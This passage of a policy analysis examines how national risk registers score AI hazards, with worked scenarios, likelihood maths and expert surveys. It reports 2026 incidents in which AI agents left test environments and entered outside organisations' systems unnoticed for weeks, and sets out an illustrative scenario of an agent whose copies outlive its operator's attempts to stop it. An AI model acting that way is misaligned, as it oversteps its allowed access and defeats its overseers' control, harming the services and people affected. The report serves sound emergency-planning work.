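For AI, the researchers gave no figure. They called the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends on many factors, including how people decide to build and use the systems. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of its likelihood or consequences. They were also unsure how much the risk would change over the following decade.

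The consequences were somewhat clearer. AI could amplify existing catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, or leave humans disempowered. The researchers' chart of the evidence separated "AI's effects on existing risks" from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a highly capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. In register terms, they treated AI both as a driver of other risks and as a risk in itself.

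The researchers then looked for ways to make each hazard less likely, interrupt it, limit the damage, and respond and recover, which is the part of their work that matters most for emergency planning. The AI column lists plenty of preventive measures, such as developing safe systems, pausing development until there are safety protocols, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and retaining the ability to roll a system back. It lists nothing for limiting the damage. Under response and recovery, the researchers wrote "not applicable", given the uncertainty about how a catastrophe would unfold and end.

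This conclusion is strange. Nobody knows which bacterium or virus will cause the next pandemic either, yet the same researchers recommended developing medical countermeasures for one faster. Those countermeasures would be just as useful if AI helped somebody start the pandemic. Uncertainty about the cause of an emergency is the usual argument for the all-hazards approach. "Not applicable" may be a fair answer for a permanent loss of human control, which is much harder to plan for, but that reasoning doesn't extend to a power grid failure that AI helped cause.

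Two of the recommendations from Willis and colleagues conflict on AI. They advised governments to develop plans when adequate evidence supports the assessment, which by their own account excluded AI in 2024. They also advised adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve, which would cover AI. The second recommendation seems the better guide for a register, because officials have to plan with whatever evidence they have.

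### The European Union: national duties and a missing common picture

In the EU, member states do most of the risk assessment. A 2013 EU law on civil protection requires them to assess risks at national or regional level and send the European Commission a summary every three years. A 2022 directive on critical infrastructure also requires them to assess risks to essential services at least every four years. Neither law requires an entry on AI, so each government decides whether to include one.

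The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) lists among the EU's weaknesses the lack of an integrated assessment of risks, threats and their cascading effects, including those that start outside the EU, and promises to produce one. The Commission's *Preparedness* page presents this assessment as a key action in a strategy built on an all-hazards approach, which the American order of the same month told officials to move away from.

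Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible for preparedness, has described the planned document as the first to combine climate, security, health and technology risks. In *Speech by Commissioner Lahbib to the Committee on the Environment*, she told the European Parliament that the Commission would present it in 2026. There was no sign of a published version by early December. "Technology risks" should include AI, but outsiders can't tell until the text appears whether AI will have a scenario, a score or a few paragraphs.

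A European assessment could reveal where countries are counting on help that wouldn't be available, which 27 separate national assessments can't do. Countries normally help each other in an emergency. If Greece has a bad wildfire, its neighbours can send aircraft, and rescEU, the EU's shared reserve of emergency resources, can send more. This works because fires rarely burn everywhere at once. But if an AI service used by hospitals across Europe failed, many countries would be hit in the same hour and would all need the same few engineers. A national assessor who assumed that help would come from abroad would underestimate the impact, and could discover the mistake only by looking at other countries' plans.

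The scientific groundwork is under way. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a report supporting the strategy that examines 47 risks, with attention to emerging ones and to unlikely, high-impact events. Politics may be a greater obstacle than the science. Preparedness remains mainly a national responsibility, and only eight member states want a stronger EU role in it, according to bst europe, a policy site. Some governments worry that the Commission will overreach, and national administrative systems differ widely. The Commission can therefore publish a common assessment, but it will struggle to make governments plan for the risks in it.

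In the EU, as in Washington, the threat assessment came first. On 9 July 2026, member states' ambassadors sent ministers the Council of the EU's *Common Understanding* (2026), an assessment of the EU's strategic environment that is marked restricted. CSDS (2026), a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compared it with the 2021 edition, which emphasised cyber and space risks, hybrid threats and climate change. The new edition gives more weight to technologies, supply chains, critical raw materials and finance. This wider scope is useful for assessing AI, which in Europe relies on imported chips and a few foreign suppliers. But the assessment is about the pressure that outsiders can put on Europe, and does not address how a particular country would cope with it.

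### Four national systems

**Ireland** has looked closely at the part of the formula that threat assessments leave out. After identifying AI as a systemic risk in a national cyber risk assessment, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) published the *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers public bodies' use of AI. Officials reviewed the literature, surveyed and interviewed public organisations, and wrote risk scenarios for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement.

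They found that AI adoption was early but accelerating. Most organisations had some policies and basic security, but few monitored their AI systems specifically, and many had trouble finding staff with the right skills. Some employees were using unapproved AI tools. NCSC-IE was particularly concerned about AI agents. These often hold powerful login credentials, so an intruder who took over an agent could steal data or disrupt services widely.

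One of NCSC-IE's examples is close to a risk register scenario. If attackers compromised a company that supplies live data to government AI systems, several public services could fail together. A national assessor could add how many people would lose which services, and for how long. NCSC-IE, however, wrote for the technology chiefs and senior managers of public bodies, and tells them to begin by assessing their own systems. Its work is therefore a good source of evidence about vulnerability, but it can't replace the separate national risk assessments in which Ireland compares AI with floods and pandemics.

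**Switzerland** has one of the most quantitative methods. The Federal Office for Civil Protection writes a scenario for each hazard, and experts estimate the damage on 12 indicators covering people, the environment, the economy and society. The office then converts the results into Swiss francs so it can add them up. For natural disasters and accidents, it estimates how often the scenario would occur. For deliberate attacks, experts instead judge how plausible the scenario is, because past frequency is a poor guide.

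The 2020 edition analysed 44 hazards, including a cyber attack, but had no separate entry for AI. Its method could accommodate one fairly easily. Officials would rate an AI-assisted attack by plausibility and a malfunction by frequency, so they would not have to claim the same kind of knowledge about both. Loss of control would be harder to classify, because it is neither an ordinary accident nor a deliberate attack by a person.

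**Canada's** federal emergency management department, Public Safety Canada, published the first National Risk Profile in 2023. It examined earthquakes, wildfires and floods in depth, along with the country's capabilities for dealing with them. It had no entry for AI. Starting with hazards that have a long record makes sense for a new programme, but it means that officials don't assess new technologies until they have finished with the older hazards.

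**New Zealand** discloses much less. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet maintains a National Risk Register, and individual agencies are responsible for coordinating work on particular risks. The government doesn't publish the full register, so the public can't check whether AI has an entry or what score it received. Ministers may get franker advice this way, but businesses and researchers, who often know the most about AI, can't challenge any assumptions the register makes about it.

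The Swiss and Canadian editions predate the recent advances in AI agents, and later editions may treat AI differently. For now, none of these systems includes a published national AI score that a British risk owner could use for comparison.

| Government | Document | Where AI appears | Score for AI | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Risk Register, ordered in March 2025 | The order does not mention it | None public | National security adviser, with the budget office |
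| United States | Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Its own section, under technological challenges | None | Intelligence agencies, under the director of national intelligence |
| United States | Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, 2024 | One of six hazards | Likelihood "deeply uncertain"; no figure | Department of Homeland Security and FEMA; RAND did the analysis |
| European Union | Comprehensive Risk and Threat Assessment, promised for 2026 | Technology risks are in its scope | None public | European Commission |
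| Ireland | AI cyber risk assessment for public bodies, 2026 | The subject of the whole document | No score against other national risks | NCSC-IE; each public body for its own systems |
| Switzerland | National risk analysis, 2020 | No separate entry | None | Federal Office for Civil Protection |
| Canada | National Risk Profile, 2023 | No entry | None | Public Safety Canada |
| New Zealand | National Risk Register, not published in full | Not public | Not public | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with coordinating agencies |

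## Writing an AI scenario that can be assessed

When officials decide that an AI threat needs a new or revised scenario, the department that owns the risk writes it. The scenario needs more detail than "AI could cripple essential services", because the risk owner has to estimate its impact. According to guidance for an earlier NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, the Cabinet Office sends each risk owner a spreadsheet for estimating how many people would die, how many would need evacuation or shelter, what the event would cost, and how badly it would disrupt services such as transport, energy, water and health.

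### From a worry to an event

Suppose a health official worries that AI will make hospitals unsafe. To turn that worry into a scenario that can be assessed, the official has to decide seven things. The figures in this example are invented.

- Initiating event: a supplier updates a model that 60 hospitals use to decide which emergency patients to treat first.
- Actor or fault: nobody intends any harm, and the fault lies in the update. A deliberate version would need evidence about attackers and have the shorter assessment window.
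- Affected systems: the order in which emergency departments see patients. Medical records and ambulances work normally.
- Scale: the model ranks 20,000 patients a day and puts 2% of them dangerously low, which is 400 people.
- Duration: staff take five days to notice the pattern and two more to switch the model off everywhere, so the total reaches 2,800.
- Existing safeguards: nurses overrule the model in half of the dangerous cases, leaving 1,400 patients at risk.
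- End state: every hospital has gone back to ranking patients by hand and has traced the 1,400.

Any of these numbers could be wrong, but unlike the original worry, they are specific enough to correct. An emergency nurse on an expert panel might point out that tired staff overrule software much less than half the time, and the owner could change the figure.

The assumption about safeguards often matters most. In the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for electricity infrastructure, the attack causes a total failure of the national transmission system, and everyone without a generator loses power at once. The entry for civil nuclear sites assumes that a safeguard works. The operator may have to shut a site down in a controlled way, and the grid temporarily loses that site's supply. Both are cyber attacks on the power system, but a planner would prepare for them very differently. The Record,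 a cyber security news site, noted that the 2023 register rated most cyber attacks on infrastructure as moderate and a grid failure as catastrophic.

Many AI safeguards belong to the company that built the model. A risk owner can inspect the manual valves at a pumping station, but it is much harder to check whether a developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. The scenario should therefore state whether the risk owner has seen evidence that the monitoring works.

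### What "reasonable" excludes

The UK government's older *National risk register of civil emergencies* excluded "highly implausible" scenarios, while its 2026 guide excludes "highly unlikely extremes". For floods, these are nearly the same test, because a long record shows both what can happen and how often. For AI, the tests differ, because an expert may find every step of a scenario believable and still have no idea how likely the whole scenario is.

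The earlier NSRA guidance generally required officials to have evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event happening in the next year. (It also gives this figure as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too small.) For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry one out, and that the country was vulnerable.

A writer can reach that floor without noticing. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that hackers disable a water company this year. The writer adds a drought, then a failure of the backup systems, then neighbouring companies that can't help, then hospital tanks that run dry, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If these events were independent, the full story would have a 1 in 100,000 chance, even though no single addition seemed far-fetched. The true chance would be higher because the events are linked: a drought would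 also keep the neighbours busy and drain the tanks faster. The writer therefore needs to understand how the events affect each other to decide which variations to cut.

Loss of control does not fit either version of the test well, because it has no past record and no human attacker. The guidance also allowed officials to set a risk aside as "under review" if there was too little evidence to assess it. That is sensible when evidence will accumulate anyway, but evidence about AI agents mostly comes from tests that somebody has to commission, and a department has little reason to commission them for a risk it has set aside.

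Expert disagreement makes a loss-of-control scenario harder to assess. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that opinions on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary greatly. It also judged in February that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to cause this. If a panel simply votes on whether such a scenario is "plausible", the result will mostly reflect who is on the panel.

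The owner would do better to ask each expert which step they doubt. Most might accept that an agent could get into another organisation's systems, and disagree only about whether it could keep running once its operator tried to stop it. The owner can then record the disputed step and the evidence that would settle it. If the panel rejects that step, the main scenario should end before it, with the remaining steps kept as a variation.

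The Cabinet Office's electricity entry is a precedent for including a step that nobody has observed. According to the entry, Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, and similar events abroad had natural causes, not cyber attacks. Officials still wrote a scenario in which a cyber attack causes a national blackout, because cyber attacks and national blackouts have each happened separately. The same reasoning supports a scenario about an AI agent, though less strongly, because engineers understand how a grid collapses much better than anyone understands how an agent would behave outside human control.

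### How the influenza scenario misdirected planning

The influenza scenario that the UK used before 2023 appears in an older National Risk Assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. A separate entry covered new infectious diseases, but officials expected far fewer cases from them than from influenza.

The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The influenza scenario allowed for more deaths than Covid-19 went on to cause in the UK, so anyone checking only the severity would have thought the country well prepared. But influenza already had antiviral drugs, which the government could stockpile, and a familiar route to a vaccine. Planners also expected it to spread too fast to stop. When Covid-19 arrived, it had no proven drug or vaccine, and the country needed mass testing, contact tracing and support for people it had told to stay at home.

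The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released the more general scenario that replaced the influenza one. The cause in this scenario is a new pathogen of any kind, with an "unassumed transmission route". The 2026 guide calls it "disease X" and warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%.

This avoids having to guess which disease will occur, but it leaves out information that planners need. Masks, for example, help against an airborne virus but not against one carried by mosquitoes. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) instead sets out a reasonable worst case for each risk included in its own assessment, across seven themes that include respiratory, gastrointestinal and insect-borne disease.

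A register needs several AI scenarios for the same reason. If the only scenario is a cyber attack, the government will pay for better cyber defence and may have nobody ready to trace patients after a hospital model has given wrong answers for a week. A single general scenario, such as "a serious AI incident", would be too broad for the government to work out what to buy.

Each additional scenario takes up officials' and experts' time, and the earlier NSRA guidance discouraged scenarios with very similar consequences. A reasonable compromise is to score one scenario for each kind of response, then write variations that change whatever the plan depends on most. Government scientists did something like this during the pandemic. Their *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020) came with two further scenarios, which made different assumptions about how fast the epidemic would grow as the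 government relaxed and reimposed restrictions. The Cabinet Office had doubts about relying on a single worst case. After the 2019 NSRA, it asked the Royal Academy of Engineering what the alternatives would add, according to a review published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

### Candidates from 2026

The International AI Safety Report is a good source of candidates because it covers the whole field. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, are chronic. Among the malicious uses, biological attacks, cyber attacks and political manipulation already have register entries that an owner can revise. The register has least to build on for malfunctions, which are unreliable systems and loss of control.

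Two kinds of event in 2026 supply some of the missing detail. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. Five days after the fixes, the only successful attacks SC Media UK had reported were on a researcher's decoy servers, so the visible disruption came from defenders' precautions. A scenario writer could use this to describe an emergency in which thousands of organisations have to repair the same software in the same week, and many switch services off while they do it.

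The other events involved AI agents that got out of test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents knocked out one of its internal services and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not affect OpenAI's customers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models entered the systems of three organisations. In one case, code that a model had published ran on 15 systems outside the test.

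For a planner, the most useful detail is how long these incidents went unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but the company didn't find them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's staff also missed their models' behaviour for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). The harm was small in all these cases, and Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere.

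### Illustration: an AI-assisted attack on a water company

The 2026 register's entry on water is a sound base for an AI scenario. In it, malware cuts one company off from its controls. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a large population loses water and wastewater services, and the harm falls in a band of up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

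Recent attacks in the United States support the early part of this scenario. Operators could not monitor or control their systems, and some places flooded or lost water pressure, according to a summary of federal findings in Frantz Ward's *Escalating Cyber Threats to U.S. Water Systems*. The US Environmental Protection Agency and its partner agencies have warned water companies about attackers linked to Iran. In July 2026, coordinated attacks hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, noted that investigators had not publicly named the attacker, and its summary does not attribute any part of the attacks to AI.

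*Illustrative scenario, not an official one:*

> On a Friday evening in a dry August, hackers working for a hostile state attack three neighbouring water companies at once, using AI to do work that would otherwise have taken a much larger team. Two of the companies keep control of their systems but hold on to their engineers and tankers in case the hackers try again. The third, which supplies 1.5 million people, can no longer monitor or operate its pumps and treatment works from the control room. Staff run the larger sites by hand, but there aren't enough trained people for the rest. By Saturday night 300,000 people have no running water, and another 400,000 have to boil theirs because low pressure may have let dirty water into the pipes. Untreated sewage reaches two rivers. Four hospitals cancel everything except emergency treatment, and two of them move patients elsewhere when the tankers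 can't keep up. The company hands out bottled water but misses many people who can't leave home. About 40 people die and 350 need hospital treatment. Everyone has running water again after nine days, and people can stop boiling it after four weeks. The company works partly by hand for four months. The emergency ends when staff can monitor and operate every site from the control room again.

| Element | Evidence or assumption |
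|---|---|
| A state attacks a water company | Evidence. RUSI, a defence think tank, reports the NCSC's belief that states were behind about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting UK infrastructure in a year |
| AI lets the hackers attack three companies at once | Assumption. The Minnesota attacks show that many systems can be hit together, but not that AI makes it easier |
| Staff lose sight and control, and pressure falls | Evidence, from the US attacks |
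| Staff can run the larger sites by hand | Assumption, which each company could test |
| 300,000 people lose water and 400,000 have to boil it | Assumption |
| Hospitals struggle | Evidence for the effect, which the UK Government and GAO, the US Congress's auditor, both expect; assumption for the number of hospitals |
| Repairs take four months | Partly evidence: the official entry allows several months, though that is itself a judgement |
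| Nine days without water, four weeks of boiling it | Assumption |
| 40 deaths and 350 people in hospital | Assumption, within the official band |
| The emergency ends when full control returns | Assumption, which planners can choose |

AI's whole contribution to the scenario depends on the assumption in the second row. The NCSC's forecast of AI-powered attacks within two years makes that assumption reasonable but doesn't support the figure of three companies. The owner should therefore also write a version without AI, in which the hackers attack one company and its neighbours send help straight away. Comparing the two versions would show what AI adds.

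### Illustration: an AI agent that its operator can't stop

*Illustrative scenario, not an official one:*

> An AI company abroad is testing a new agent. The agent gets out of the test environment and into other organisations' systems, where nobody notices it for 12 days. When the company finds out, it stops every copy on its own machines, but other copies keep running elsewhere and the company doesn't know how many. Some are on the machines of a cloud provider that hosts services for British hospitals, councils, banks and shops. They make these services slow, then unreliable. The provider can't separate the agent's work from its customers' work quickly enough, so three days after the discovery it shuts down its UK data centres to stop the spread. The shutdown lasts 36 hours. A third of the country's hospitals lose their appointments and test results and go back to paper. Some benefit payments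 arrive late, and many shops accept only cash. Organisations with a second provider carry on, and everyone's backups survive. About 25 people die because a test or treatment came too late. Most services return within five days. For another three weeks copies keep reappearing, and the provider has to switch off parts of its network for hours at a time. Nobody has made any demands. The emergency ends after 30 days with no sign of the agent, although nobody can prove that the last copy has gone.

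| Element | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|
| An agent leaves a test and enters other organisations' systems | Evidence, from the 2026 incidents |
| Nobody notices for 12 days | Evidence that weeks can pass; the figure of 12 is an assumption |
| Copies survive after the operator stops its own | Assumption. Anthropic found no such copying in its incidents |
| The agent disrupts a public cloud provider | Assumption. The known outage affected a developer's internal service |
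| The provider shuts down its own data centres | Assumption. The websites that limited access over PHP are a much smaller precedent |
| Hospitals, payments and shops fail together | Evidence that one fault can do this, from the July 2024 IT outage; assumption for the extent |
| Backups and second providers work | Assumption |
| 36 hours, five days, three weeks | Assumption |
| 25 deaths | Assumption |
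| The emergency ends after 30 quiet days | Assumption, because there is no agreed test for when such an agent has gone |

This scenario has much less evidence behind it than the water attack, and most of it depends on the third row. If no copies survive, the operator stops the agent on the day it finds out, and the result looks like the incidents of July 2026. Experts should reject the scenario if they think copies can't survive; otherwise, the government should be testing whether they can.

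The end state also needs more thought than it would for a flood, because people can see when floodwater has gone down. Hospitals would want to know when they could safely reconnect. Somebody has to decide in advance how many days without a further incident are enough, or each organisation will choose its own number.

### Common faults

Scenario writers can go wrong in several ways, some of which pull in opposite directions.

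- The scenario is too vague to score. "AI disrupts critical infrastructure" could mean a slow website or a month without electricity, so two assessors could give it scores of 1 and 5 and both be right.
- It is too specific. A scenario about one version of one model will be out of date within months. The earlier NSRA guidance also let officials set a risk aside if its description was so narrow that they couldn't complete the assessment.
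- It is too extreme to plan for. If AI has permanently taken power from every government, there are no responders left to equip. A writer who takes this danger seriously can still write a useful scenario about its first week, when people could still do something.
- It copies the last incident. A writer who copied the agent incidents of July 2026 exactly would conclude that customers don't notice when an agent escapes. Changing one important fact, such as whose systems the agent reaches, helps to avoid this.
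- AI makes no difference to the response, so the scenario duplicates an existing entry.
- It combines two emergencies in one score. The dry August in the water illustration is close to the limit. A full drought would be a second emergency, and nobody could tell how much of the harm came from the hackers.

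## Estimating likelihood without a historical record

After writing a scenario, the risk owner has to estimate how likely it is. For a river flood, the owner can start with decades of rainfall and river-level records. No AI agent has caused a national emergency by escaping its operator's control, so the owner of that risk has to work from tests, near misses and expert opinion. The owner still has to produce a score that ministers can compare with the flood's.

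### The five bands and the two official methods

The UK scores likelihood from 1 to 5, and each score covers a range of probabilities. The government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists these ranges beside the terms that British intelligence analysts use for probability, and the 2026 edition keeps the same ranges.

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening at least once in the assessment window | Intelligence analysts' term |
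|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Anything from "unlikely" (25–35%) to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | "Highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

In the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each likelihood band represents a chance about five times that of the band below it. Such wide bands help with AI because a risk owner who can't tell whether a chance is 7% or 20% can still give it the right score.

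The analysts' terms are less helpful because "remote chance" covers the three lowest bands. In an intelligence report it could mean 4% or 0.1%, so the risk owner has to ask for a number. The top band begins at only 25% because officials expect everything in the assessment to be fairly unlikely, so an almost certain AI incident would get the same score as one with a 30% chance.

For accidents and natural hazards, officials use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the percentage chance of the scenario occurring over five years. For malicious acts, they assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into a percentage for the next two years. The published description gives no formula for combining them. The UK Government says in its 2026 guide that it uses the shorter window because malicious threats can change much more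 quickly.

The first method suits ordinary malfunctions, since hospitals, for example, can count how often software updates go wrong. The second suits AI-assisted cyber attacks, but neither suits loss of control.

The first method needs data, and a few years without a disaster are very weak evidence. If the risk were constant, the country would have to go about 290 years without an event before an assessor could be 95% confident that the five-year chance of one was under 5%. AI agents are far newer than that, and those in use today will differ from those in use in 2030.

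The second method needs an attacker with intentions. An intelligence agency can use a hostile state's past behaviour and private communications to judge what it wants. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be nobody who wants the resulting harm. An assessor could replace intent with propensity, meaning how often a system does things its operator didn't want, and then ask what the system could do and whether anyone could stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company's assessment of its own models, has roughly this structure. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment (goals or behaviour that conflict with what people want) is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

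The remaining choice is the period over which to assess likelihood. Loss of control isn't malicious, so the default is five years. But the government uses two years for attacks because they change quickly, and that reason applies at least as strongly to AI. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, as it has in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years. Nobody should base a score on that figure, but it shows how much an assessor has to assume about 2031.

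### How changes in the rate and the window affect the score

The figures in these examples are invented, and each example except the last assumes that successful attacks arrive independently at a constant average rate.

Suppose a scenario has a chance *p* of happening in one window. The chance of getting through that window without it is 1 − *p*. If AI triples the rate, the country faces as much danger in one window as it used to face in three, so the chance of getting through becomes (1 − *p*)³. More generally, if the rate rises by a factor of *k*:

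New chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Take a 4% chance that hackers shut down a regional water supply in the next two years. AI triples the number of attacks, while the share that succeed stays the same. The new chance is 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, and the score rises from 3 to 4. (It isn't quite 12% because two attacks might succeed in the same window, and the register only asks whether the scenario happens at least once.)

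Suppose an attack on a port already has a 5.1% chance, and AI raises the rate of successful attacks fivefold, a bigger increase than in the water example. The chance rises to 1 − 0.949⁵, or about 23%, but the score stays at 4. A minister who saw only the scores would conclude that AI mattered for water and not for ports, so owners should record the percentage and the multiplier as well as the score.

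The length of the assessment window can change a risk's score even when the danger stays the same. If the water attack has a 4% chance over two years, a five-year window is two and a half times as long, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.96^2.5, or about 9.7%, and the score rises from 3 to 4. An accident and an attack that happen equally often can therefore sit in different columns of the matrix. For loss of control, the decision about whether it counts as malicious could also affect its score.

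A constant rate is also an optimistic assumption for AI. Suppose the two-year chance is still 4%, but the rate doubles every year. If the first year has one unit of exposure, the first two years have 1 + 2 = 3 units and all five have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. The five-year chance is then 1 − 0.96^(31/3), or about 34%, which is a score of 5. The same judgement about the next two years can therefore give a score of 3, 4 or 5, depending on the window and the trend. An owner assessing an AI risk should give figures for both windows and state the trend assumed.

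### Measuring uplift

In the water and port examples, assessors need estimates of uplift to set the multiplier. It has two parts, because AI can increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. If AI tripled the attempts on the water company and doubled the success rate, the rate of successful attacks would be six times as high, and the 4% chance would rise to about 22%.

The cleanest way to measure the second part is a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with AI and another without. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without AI and 12 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from just over 1 to about 8.5. Applied to the water attack, that range gives a likelihood of about 4% to 29%, so the trial could show that AI helps without showing whether the score should be 3, 4 or 5.

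A trial that uses students on a practice network may also misjudge how much AI would help hostile intelligence officers, because AI may help beginners much more than experts, or much less. Attackers already have today's free models, so a trial that compares a new model with no AI at all would overstate what the new model adds.

Asking users how much AI helps them is cheaper but less reliable. Anthropic surveyed its own staff for its February 2026 risk report, to help show that its models couldn't automate research and development. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

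Testers can instead give a task to the model alone. These capability tests are good at showing that a model can do something, but they are getting worse at showing that it can't. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. A risk owner can therefore treat a good test result as the minimum an attacker with the model could do, but needs other evidence to estimate the maximum.

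Many tests also use models without the safeguards that ordinary users face. An owner might reasonably lower the estimate to allow for those safeguards, but only after checking that they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, ending in April 2026, in filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Before the gap came to light, an assessor would probably have assumed that the filters were always on.

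### What incidents can and can't show

The agent incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a historical record for loss of control. They show that an AI agent can get into outside systems without its operator intending it, which is the first step of the scenario, but it is hard to estimate a rate from them.

The AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

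Anthropic's own search gives a very different figure, about one case in 120 million transcripts. The company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found nothing as serious beyond these four.

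The one-in-five figure comes from a test that made trouble unusually easy, and the one-in-120-million figure includes a huge number of tasks in which the model probably had no opportunity to cause any, so neither is the rate at which AI agents escape. The four cases also aren't independent, and in one sense are a single accident, because the same outside company built all four tests and a configuration error connected the models to the internet while they were told they had no access.

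The count also depends on how thoroughly developers search. A wider search raised Anthropic's total by a third, and a company that never searched would report zero. If every developer were required to search, reported incidents would rise sharply the next year, even if the models were behaving better. A risk owner using incident data needs to know how many opportunities for an incident there were, what safeguards were in place and how thorough the search was. With that information, near misses could support an estimate for the first step of a scenario, but not for later steps, such as copies surviving after the operator has tried to stop them, because no incident has got that far.

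### Asking experts and forecasters

Where tests and past incidents don't provide enough evidence, the owner has to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

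Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 across the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

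| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no further precautions | 95% interval for that average | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9% with further precautions. Of the 24 risks, 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further precautions, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance with them.

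These alarming figures are of little use for ranking risks on the UK's scale. Every average is between 5% and 25%, with or without precautions, so every risk would score 4 for likelihood. A risk owner also couldn't copy that score across, because the experts assessed broad categories of harm rather than a particular event in Britain. A catastrophe could happen without affecting the UK much, and an attack that killed 40 people in one English region would be a national emergency but fall far below the study's top level.

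The definition of catastrophe includes either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, so two experts who both answered 20% may have been imagining different disasters. A $100 billion loss is much less extreme than a million deaths, even though the researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks were causing that much damage every year.

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not the range in which the true probability lies. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Of the 826 experts they invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey.

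Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, include people with a good record of predicting other events. In tournaments that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison, including one that Karger and colleagues published in 2023, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, which would score 1 or 2. In the 2023 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, not one million, so its estimates should be much lower, but the definition may not explain the whole gap. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do.

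It isn't obvious which group a government should believe. The specialists know more about AI, but some of them chose the field because AI worried them. The forecasters have better track records, but nobody has one for predicting AI catastrophes. It is sensible to ask both groups and publish their answers separately, because an average would hide a disagreement of two or three likelihood bands.

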